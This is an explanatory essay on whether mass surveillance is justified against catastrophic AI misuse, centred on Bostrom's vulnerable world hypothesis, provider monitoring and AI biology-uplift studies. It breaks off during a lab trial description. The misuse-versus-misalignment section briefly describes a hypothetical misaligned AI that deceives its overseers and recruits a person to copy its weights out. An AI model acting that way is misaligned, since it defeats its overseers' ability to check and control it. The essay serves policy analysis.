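# Mass surveillance as a response to AI-enabled catastrophic misuse

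## What does it mean to use mass surveillance against catastrophic misuse of AI?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population, or of all the users of a service, without prior suspicion of any individual. Some philosophers and policy writers think the danger of catastrophic misuse may one day make mass surveillance necessary. They reason that punishment does not deter an attacker who is ready to die, so the authorities would have to stop the attack during its preparation, and they cannot know beforehand whom to watch. In the best-known version of this argument, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom held that if some technology made mass destruction easy, states would have to watch their citizens so closely that the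 police could stop anyone who started to prepare an attack.

Bostrom's leading example was an imaginary nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery. AI matters to this argument because it might substitute for skill. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both, because someone with the training to release a plague usually has a career, a settled life and a lot to lose. Exceptions include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which obtained the nerve gas sarin and killed 14 people with it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei fears that a capable model could talk an unskilled person through the hard steps, so that people who have only the motive would gain the ability as well. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new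 models after tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse differs from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), separates the two by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who might tell the system to help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, it is the system itself, which might give its overseers confident answers that survive their checks even though it has the information to tell that the answers are wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly classifies risks by who bears primary responsibility for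 the harm. The two problems can also occur together, and Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy it out of its developer's computers.

Progress on misalignment would not eliminate misuse and might make it worse, because a system that reliably does what people ask is also more useful to people who ask for terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that, for future AI agents with general intelligence, many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though other techniques could in principle avoid this.

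The difference between misuse and misalignment matters for surveillance because the suspect in a misuse case is a person with a legal right to keep their correspondence private. Companies also monitor their models for misalignment, and both kinds of monitoring can use the same records, since a conversation log contains what the user asked and what the model did.

### What there is to watch

Someone planning an attack with the help of AI could leave traces in daily life, in conversations with an AI system, in the use of computing hardware and in orders for materials. Different people would monitor each of these, and they would see very different things.

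Police forces and intelligence services watch people, often with data that companies gathered for other purposes. They can learn where a phone or a car has been, whom its owner calls, and what the owner posts and buys. According to the journalist James Ball's *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), US federal agencies legally buy bulk datasets that can attach a real name to an anonymous social media account, and a single use of that account to log in to a delivery service may be enough to make the link. Networks of cameras that read number plates add a record of movements. For years, the practical limit was how much of this material people could review. Ball gives the example of London, where cameras are everywhere but hardly anyone looks at the recordings, and argues that current language models can review them. Bostrom imagined an extreme form of surveillance in which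 everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around their neck. The tag streams video and sound to software, which alerts a human officer when it detects something suspicious.

The company that runs an AI model can see each prompt (the text that a user sends), each answer, and the account behind them. Checking these for misuse is called provider monitoring. Shah and colleagues list the usual means of detection: programs called classifiers that score how likely an exchange is to be harmful, readings of the model's internal activity, and checks by human staff. A company that finds signs of misuse can refuse to answer, restrict the account or, as OpenAI does in some cases, tell the police. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, covers monitoring and access control alongside three safeguards that don't involve watching users: filtering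 a model's training data, shaping its behaviour with further training, and testing it before release.

Advanced AI needs so much computing power that governments could monitor who acquires it. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to Bengio and colleagues, and specialised chips are one of the main inputs. Governments could require chip makers to record who buys those chips, and require cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report their largest customers. They would then see names, quantities and locations, but ordinarily not what a customer was computing. They would notice someone building a powerful model much sooner than someone misusing an existing one, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

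Surveillance can also cover the physical materials and equipment a biological attacker needs. Firms that make DNA to order can see both the sequence and the customer, and suppliers and laboratory managers can see who acquires and uses equipment. Bostrom suggested leaving all DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine. But at the start of 2026, as Amodei noted, no US federal rule even required DNA synthesis firms to screen orders for pathogens.

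Chokepoint monitoring tracks a scarce input, such as chips or DNA orders, instead of people at large. It affects far fewer people than a freedom tag would, but it fails if the dangerous ingredients are common, which is why Bostrom counted such measures as only partial protection.

### Mass and targeted surveillance

In traditional surveillance, such as telephone tapping, the investigator already has some reason to suspect the person being watched. *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2015), a study by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, uses telephone tapping as its example of targeted surveillance. Its second volume defines targeted surveillance as surveillance that presupposes prior suspicion of an individual or organisation, and untargeted surveillance as surveillance that starts without it.

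In practice the two overlap, because a service can collect everyone's data, filter them, and only then choose a target. Lawyers and officials therefore disagree about when surveillance begins. David Anderson, who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws for the government, wrote in a 2016 report, which FRA quotes, that collecting and keeping data in bulk "does not equate to so-called 'mass surveillance'", since any decent legal system restricts who may look at the data and why. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, cited in FRA's 2015 volume, took nearly the opposite view, that the mere existence of a law permitting such measures can infringe privacy.

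The same disagreement applies to AI companies. A company whose classifier scans every conversation monitors all its users, whether or not it suspects them. This is mass surveillance as defined at the outset, even if staff see only a tiny fraction of the conversations. Following Anderson's reasoning, one could argue that it isn't. Either way, it is much narrower than a freedom tag because it covers one service and, if the company keeps to its purpose, looks for only a few kinds of content.

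### Content, metadata and encryption

Content is the message itself, and metadata are the facts around it, such as who sent it, to whom, when and from where. For a telephone call, the content is the conversation and the metadata are roughly what appears on the bill. For an AI system, the content is the prompt and the answer, and the metadata include the account name, the payment details and the hours of use. An outsider can learn a good deal about a caller from metadata alone, such as a list of calls to a clinic, a lawyer and a trade union, and computers can sort such lists more easily than they can interpret speech.

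End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message has nothing readable to give the police, though it may still know who wrote to whom and when. Governments that want to find illegal material in such messages have therefore considered client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a message before encrypting it.

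Conversations with AI systems mostly lack this protection. Encryption protects the prompt on its way to the company, but the company's computers then decrypt it, because the model ordinarily needs readable text to produce an answer. Confiding in a chatbot is in this respect less private than writing to a friend on an encrypted messaging service.

### Hosted and open-weight models

All this assumes that a company stands between the user and the model. That is true of hosted models, which run on their provider's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can see how people use ChatGPT and Claude. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. The weights are the trained parameters that set how strongly the model's artificial neurons act on one another, and whoever has them has, for practical purposes, the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes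 its models this way.

When a person runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no one else receives the prompts. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot recall such a model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. But many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can see their prompts. A provider also cannot see how a stolen copy of its model is used, which is why Shah and colleagues treat the security of the weights as part of the defence against misuse.

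### Bulk collection and the Snowden disclosures

Much of the evidence about whether mass surveillance works, and how it affects the people under it, comes from programmes the United States ran after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They relied on bulk collection, in which an intelligence service gathers a large body of data first and searches it for suspects afterwards. An American presidential directive defines the term as collection without "discriminants", meaning search terms or identifiers that narrow what is collected. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) criticises this definition as imprecise, because the directive explains discriminants only by example. Because of this vagueness, collection could take in a great many people under no suspicion without counting as "bulk". FRA's 2015 volume gives the example of a discriminant that covers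 all email addresses used in communications with Yemen.

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first story based on classified documents disclosed by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The story revealed a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over the call records of millions of customers. Later stories described programmes run by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. One of them, PRISM, collected stored emails, photographs and documents from American internet companies by demanding data that matched court-approved search terms. PRISM could obtain material that had been encrypted in transit because the companies held readable copies.

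The telephone programme is the best documented. David Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that studied the programme with access to classified material. In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014) told Congress in February 2014 that the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. These records included the numbers, date, time and duration of each call, but not the conversation. An analyst could search the database for a number only after one of 22 designated officials had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" linking it to terrorism. The search returned every number in contact with the first one, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out.

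If each telephone had been in contact with 100 others and no contacts overlapped, a search three steps out from one suspicious number would have brought in about a million numbers (100 × 100 × 100). So the programme collected data without suspicion, and although it required suspicion before a search, the results included large numbers of people under no suspicion.

Medine's board concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, did not authorise the programme, partly because the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. It found no evidence of bad faith. Researchers have since compared how people behaved before and after the disclosures of June 2013, a rare case in which a large public learned on a known date that it was under surveillance.

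### Three questions

Bostrom wrote that his argument supports surveillance roughly in proportion to the probability that a technology of mass destruction will come within easy reach, and he called whether that will happen an open question. For AI, the size of the threat depends on how much a model adds to what a malicious person could do without it, and on how many people would want to use it to cause mass destruction.

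According to Bostrom, whether monitoring would work depends partly on how long the preparations take, whether anyone can observe them, and whether they look different from lawful activity. The last condition is hard to meet with AI, because a virology student and a would-be poisoner may ask a model similar questions. Open-weight models also make preparations harder to observe.

Mass surveillance could itself be dangerous. Bostrom acknowledged that better tools of social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. Amodei lists AI surveillance among the ways governments might entrench autocracy, and he thinks the use of AI to seize power deserves more worry, probably substantially more, than its use by individuals and small groups to destroy. Someone who agrees could accept that AI misuse is a catastrophic threat and still reject mass surveillance as the response.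 Bostrom said almost nothing about these downsides in 2019 because he considered them already well known, and he left others to weigh them.

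## How does the vulnerable-world argument lead to surveillance?

Bostrom's argument starts with a guess about future inventions and ends with police surveillance of everyone. He did not number its steps, but they are roughly as follows.

1. People keep inventing things, and nobody can uninvent a technology.
2. Some future technology may let an individual or a small group cause mass destruction cheaply, with common materials.
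3. Among billions of people, a few would do it, even at the cost of their own lives.
4. Secrecy, threats of punishment, control of materials and attempts to change people's motives would not stop all of them.
5. The police would therefore have to catch each attacker during the preparations.
6. Nobody knows beforehand who the attackers are, so the police would have to watch everyone, in every country.
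7. The technology might spread within days, while such a system would take years to build, so it would have to exist already.

A person who rejects step 2 can ignore the rest of the argument, while one who rejects only step 7 could accept mass surveillance in principle but wait for the danger to appear before building it.

### Black balls and easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful. For example, physicists thought of the chain reaction before they learned that an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

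Nick Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes" supposes that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the chain reaction, realises that glass, metal and a battery are enough for a bomb. He can't tell his colleagues why they must keep quiet without spreading the secret, and without a reason they are unlikely to listen. If he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the government has to close university departments without explaining why, and some of the displaced students work out the reason. Scientists in other countries make the same discovery. After the first cities are destroyed, governments try to restrict the materials, but a modern economy can't do without metal, and broken glass remains easy to find for years.

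In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, states survive through police raids on homes, rewards for informers, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot execution of people caught with banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until no one is left who can build a bomb.

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives some reasons to take seriously the possibility of an easy route to mass destruction, though it may sound too fanciful to base policy on. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. He also responds to the objection that if an easy route existed, it would already have occurred in nature. Random natural processes cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, whereas a person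 who understands the physics can look for the dangerous ones.

### The hypothesis and its four types

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

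- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a serious crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Most pursue their own interests to a large extent, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

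Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion out of 8 billion people), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. He notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He set the threshold below extinction because he thinks a catastrophe of this size would be enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

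He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could cross the threshold.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups with very unusual motives | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike: a nuclear power can destroy its rival without suffering retaliation | Powerful states with strong incentives to attack | Global governance |
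| Type-2b | Worse global warming: the climate reacts far more strongly to emissions | A great many ordinary people, each doing a little damage for a small gain | Global governance and, usually, ordinary law enforcement |
| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets: a physics experiment sets off a reaction that destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who run into a hidden risk | More caution, which Bostrom thinks a weak protection |

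Only Type-1 vulnerabilities call for preventive policing as the central remedy, because even one attacker may be too many. Polluters do their damage slowly, so a state can fine them afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. If a state plans a first strike, its own police will not stop it.

Bostrom says little in the paper about the dangers of AI. He lists it among the technologies that might give states a reason to attack, and he treats a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible Type-2a case. But he counts ideas and procedures as technology, so an AI model that could teach novices to make a pandemic pathogen would fit his description of Type-1.

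### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

Step 3 is a claim about large numbers. One can put it as a product:

expected attacks = people able to attack × share of them willing × chance that an attempt succeeds

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. If all of them could build a bomb and every attempt succeeded, the 8,000 attacks would each have to kill 150,000 people on average to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the 80 attacks would each have to kill 15 million on average.

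The result is very different if the weapon requires rare skills. If only 100,000 people in the world could make it, the expected number of willing attackers among them would be 0.1, which means roughly a one in ten chance that there is even one.

Bostrom makes a similar comparison without the multiplication. If five semi-skilled people could build a bulky bomb of a few kilotons after a year's work, most cities would probably survive, and he doubts that this would count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, that certainly would count. He thinks some group would probably succeed within a few years, noting that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

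The product wrongly treats ability and willingness as unrelated. If Amodei is right that people with the training to release a plague usually have a lot to lose, the willing share of the 100,000 experts is below one in a million, and 0.1 is too high. If AI supplied the skill, both factors would change, because more people would be able to release a plague and they would be more like the general population.

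### Why the milder remedies fall short

Bostrom considers several alternatives before he turns to policing. Stopping all technological development would mean ending invention everywhere, which he regards as hopeless and, if it succeeded, a catastrophe in itself. He does favour holding back particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. More generally, he wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. This gains time, but fails when adequate protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

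Changing people's motives would reduce the risk less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, ten, a hundred or a thousand to devastate civilization. Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Suppose a government reduces the number of attackers from 1,000 to 500. This saves civilization only if the number required lies between 500 and 1,000, a range that covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step (the base-10 logarithm of 2). The reduction therefore removes about 10 per cent of the risk if the uncertainty spans three steps (0.3 ÷ 3), and about 5 per cent if it spans six.

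Bostrom concludes that only a radical re-engineering of human nature worldwide could help much. In an endnote he cites the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who discussed such "moral enhancement" in 2012, and allows that slightly kinder people might at least cooperate better in building institutions. He also sees some use in screening people while a technology is new and only a few specialists can use it.

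He gives several reasons to expect secrecy to fail. Someone else can rediscover what one scientist conceals, and a journal that refuses a dangerous paper can't stop its author from posting it online. The more people know a secret, the more likely one of them is to decide to publish it. Scientists' debate over whether to publish certain bird flu results may have drawn more attention to them than quiet publication would have.

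Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for glass, and deterrence by definition fails with the residual. This leaves interception.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom calls his example of a system that could intercept everyone the "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century so that one unseen guard could watch any inmate. People wear monitoring devices called "freedom tags", which they may take off only in places with enough sensors of their own. "Freedom officers" in "patriot monitoring stations" can ask a wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them, and both software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom says in an endnote that the Orwellian name is intentional, as a reminder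 of all the ways such a system could be used.

Other endnotes describe variations. Suspicious footage could be anonymized and sent to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would see it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. Or the state could require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", which would bring the system closer to targeted surveillance.

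Bostrom mentions a worse alternative, in which a state without universal monitoring might imprison anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Bostrom argues that the Panopticon may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he writes, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He supposes the $140 figure and does not estimate the system's cost. Whether the percentage is right depends on how one measures GDP, which he doesn't specify in the text or the endnotes.

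At $140 per person, the cost for the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have been about $1.08 trillion. That is 0.8 per cent of world GDP that year, which the World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* put at $133 trillion. But that GDP figure uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP is much smaller at market exchange rates. The World Bank put it at nearly $80 trillion in 2017, compared with nearly $120 trillion at purchasing power parity, and $140 for each person alive that year would have been about 1.3 per cent of the smaller figure. Bostrom's claim is therefore true only at purchasing power parity, although poor countries mostly buy chips and cameras at world prices.

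The difference between 0.8 and 1.3 per cent wouldn't matter much to someone trying to save civilization, but the distribution of the cost might. The World Bank found that average consumption was below $950 per person per year in five African economies, and $140 is about 15 per cent of that. A system with gaps in the poorest countries would not do what Bostrom wants, so richer countries would have to pay for coverage there.

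Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would probably pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so save money on police, courts and prisons. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The savings would come from using the system on burglary and fraud, which is the function creep that critics of surveillance fear.

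### Building it before it is necessary

Bostrom doubts that a government that waited for a black ball to appear would have time to build a surveillance system. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result, and a blogger soon afterwards explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. In the worst case, society would have days or even hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, on top of years of political argument.

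He also doubts that a visible danger would be enough to produce agreement. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war was a real possibility, and getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom suggests developing the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance and leaving most of it unused. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez's point was that officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and available to anyone who later wanted to abuse them. Bostrom calls this risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He answers that several independent parties could each hold a veto over the system's operation, and that a careful project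 begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He adds that even if the risk of tyranny did rise, it might be worth accepting. That depends on how the two dangers compare, and he does not attempt the comparison.

A standby system has another weakness. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that a surveillance project may have bugs or design flaws that become apparent only after a period of normal operation. In a system kept on standby, these flaws would remain hidden until it was first needed, when a single miss could be fatal. A government could run exercises, but it could hardly prepare for a technology that no one has yet invented.

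### How far Bostrom commits himself

Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable-world hypothesis provides a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in favour that other reasons may outweigh. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". Newspapers and many readers have nevertheless taken him to be recommending mass surveillance. The paper's summary makes this misreading easy, since it states that a general ability to deal with inventions of this type "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom is describing there what would be necessary if such inventions are coming and if one wants protection against all of them.

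He made the same distinction in 2019 to the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell*, about seven months before the journal *Global Policy* published the final paper. The article, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, appeared in the week after he discussed the idea at the TED conference on 17 April. It reported that he had argued for mass surveillance, but it also quoted him as saying that "this paper doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that the paper describes what a general capacity to stabilize civilization would require. He conceded "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

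In practice, Bostrom advises starting with partial measures where black balls seem most likely, such as tracking key biological materials, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and making it easier for laboratory staff to report concerns. He warns that these measures might protect people only temporarily.

Critics can fairly press Bostrom on what he left out. He argues that a vulnerable world gives us a reason to build mass surveillance, then describes that surveillance in detail. This gives readers only one side of the argument, even though he clearly labels it as one side.

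### Who would do it, and how many would the police miss?

One objection is that hardly anybody wants to destroy civilization. Terrorists generally have political aims that mass death would not serve, and the few people who want mass death for its own sake tend to be isolated and incompetent. Some groups have been able to obtain terrible weapons for decades, and none has destroyed civilization.

Bostrom can grant all of this about the present. In a Type-1 vulnerability, competence by definition no longer matters much, so the historical record, which comes from a world where it did, is less informative. The objection does more damage to his figure of one in a million, for which he gives no data. He points out that people already launch crippling cyberattacks for money, ideology or curiosity, but agrees that far fewer would use a nuclear weapon. If the true share were one in a billion, there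 would be 8 such people, and whether that is too many depends on how much harm one person could do.

Another objection is that the system would have to be almost perfect. The logarithmic reasoning that shows why halving the residual achieves little also applies to policing. Police who catch nine plotters out of ten reduce the number of attackers tenfold, which is one step on the logarithmic scale. If the uncertainty covers three steps, that removes a third of the risk, and if it covers six, a sixth. Even a system that caught 99 per cent would leave two-thirds of the risk in the six-step case. These figures assume that the initial number of attackers is at the top of the range, and they depend on Bostrom's assumption that each step is equally likely. They explain why he asks for "extremely effective" policing and why an ordinary improvement in intelligence work would not be enough for him.

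The system would also have to be worldwide, because a pathogen released in one country would reach the others. Bostrom accepts this. He argues that a state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and other states would have grounds for complaint. As far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, he says, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose the scheme on everyone else in an emergency. Many people who might accept monitoring by their own elected government would reject such a scheme.

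Chris Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, proposed a system that would look only for threats above a certain scale. A commenter who had studied surveillance replied that governments would soon press to use it against ordinary terrorism, and that people would feel watched whatever the rules said. The commenter preferred something like American gun control, which requires dealers to keep sales records for at least 20 years, and suggested similar records for sales of DNA equipment. The commenter admitted that this approach would work less well against cyber weapons, because anyone can develop them on an ordinary computer. Leong agreed that limited surveillance works decently for guns but suspected that it would fail once one person could kill tens of thousands or even millions.

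### What about states?

Policing citizens does not stop a government from attacking its neighbours, and governments have killed far more people than lone fanatics have. Bostrom agrees, and thinks better domestic control might make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance.

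Some critics who share Bostrom's concern about extinction reply that a world government with such powers would itself be a source of black balls. To enforce its rule, it would want weapons that nobody else had, and it would have a motive to hold back inventions that might weaken its control, including ones that protect people. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal as insurance against states that break the rules. He also accepts that a world government guided by a bad ideology could end political progress altogether, and he mentions in an endnote that stronger policing or global governance might raise a civilization's vulnerability instead of lowering it. He and these critics differ mainly over how likely a world government is to add to the danger.

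### Is the world friendly?

One could also reject the idea that such dangerous inventions are waiting to be found, a position Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. He roughly defines it as the claim that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He held this view implicitly for most of his life, along with the principle that science does good on balance and that society should restrict only obviously harmful applications.

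Nielsen now doubts it. He cites Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and, speaking as an expert in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire and would have no reason to suspect that it was possible. Once they learned enough chemistry, however, one person with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen did not do the detailed calculations, so the example illustrates how a danger might stay hidden but is not evidence that Earth has one.

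Nielsen admits that nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because they concern all possible future technologies. How dangerous a technology is also depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a town with fire engines and building codes. People fall back on intuitions from their own fields, so a physicist who has seen simple rules produce chain reactions will be more worried than an economist. He complains that many enthusiasts for technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, although the long run of white and grey balls is weak evidence that black ones are rare.

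Nielsen's response to the danger differs from Bostrom's. He calls the Panopticon an extreme solution and suspects there are alternatives, but he also asks whether people could design surveillance that provably protects liberty.

### Defence and foresight instead of policing

In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable. Vaccines, good masks and clean indoor air might make an engineered pandemic survivable without surveillance. The programmer Vitalik Buterin's 2023 manifesto for "d/acc" calls for speeding up defensive technologies, and Nielsen sees considerable overlap with Bostrom's preference for developing protective technologies first. Nielsen criticizes both men for not explaining how to make this profitable. Markets supply too little safety because everybody benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm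 they do to others.

Some optimists go further and want faster progress in every field. They reason that if every danger has an antidote, inventing everything sooner shortens the gap between a danger and its antidote. But an antidote also has to be deployed, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker has to succeed only once, in one place. Bostrom also suspects that there may be no adequate defence against nuclear explosions.

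Where defence is possible, it compares better with surveillance than he acknowledges. If defensive measures cut the deaths from each attack tenfold, it would take roughly ten times as many attacks to cause devastation. On his own scale, that is as useful as police catching nine plotters out of ten. Defence would also work against attackers the police missed and against hostile states.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, although technologies depend on one another in ways that people can study. The map could be rough, just as a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands roughly how the parts work together. Ćirković argues that sceptics bear the burden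 of proving that such a map is impossible.

Bostrom's urn is a little less random than Ćirković claims, because Bostrom suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. A more serious difficulty is that identifying black balls in advance could itself be dangerous. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous information, and Nielsen thinks that merely naming a dangerous possibility can bring it closer. An accurate list of black balls would be extremely dangerous, so someone would have to keep it secret.

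### Could surveillance create more attackers?

Ćirković's other criticism concerns the residual. Bostrom says little about who belongs to it, and Ćirković warns against treating it as a fixed list of people. He thinks repression produces some of them. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. Ćirković calls the radicalizing influence of totalitarianism the "Ye Wenjie effect". He fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so creates demand for more surveillance.

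A novel can't show how often this happens. Ćirković cites scholars on the cult of death in totalitarian movements but doesn't estimate how many people repression turns against humanity as a whole rather than against their government. He also mentions that Ye's chief collaborator in the novel is an American billionaire radicalized by deep ecology.

On Bostrom's arithmetic, halving the residual would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. If surveillance doubled the residual, the risk would rise by about the same amount, which a competent system could easily offset. If surveillance multiplied the residual by ten, police would have to catch nine plotters out of ten just to keep the number who escape from rising. The worst case would be a system oppressive enough to make that many enemies but too unreliable to catch them.

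Ćirković accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world, but he wants governments to try mapping technology, resisting totalitarian movements and drawing people back from extremism first.

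## Has AI made mass killing easy enough for the argument to apply?

According to Bostrom, a technology could create a Type-1 vulnerability by making moderate harm so easy that hundreds of people cause it, or by making extreme harm moderately easy, since one success would then be enough to devastate civilization.

For AI, the answer depends on three numbers: how many people could carry out an attack with a model's help, how many of them would want to, and how many people one successful attack would kill. Researchers have focused on the first, mainly in biology.

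### Biology on paper

In early 2025 the best models began to beat biologists on tests of biological knowledge. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported in 2025 that models had overtaken scientists with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting.

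AI models also raise the scores of people who know little biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took a series of computer-based biology tests, some with AI models and others with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions for specialists, novices with AI averaged 28 per cent and the others 5 per cent.

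Many biologists think the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is laboratory skill, such as keeping cells alive, which a written test can't measure. Uplift on this scale would be alarming if the main obstacle were knowledge.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on skill comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

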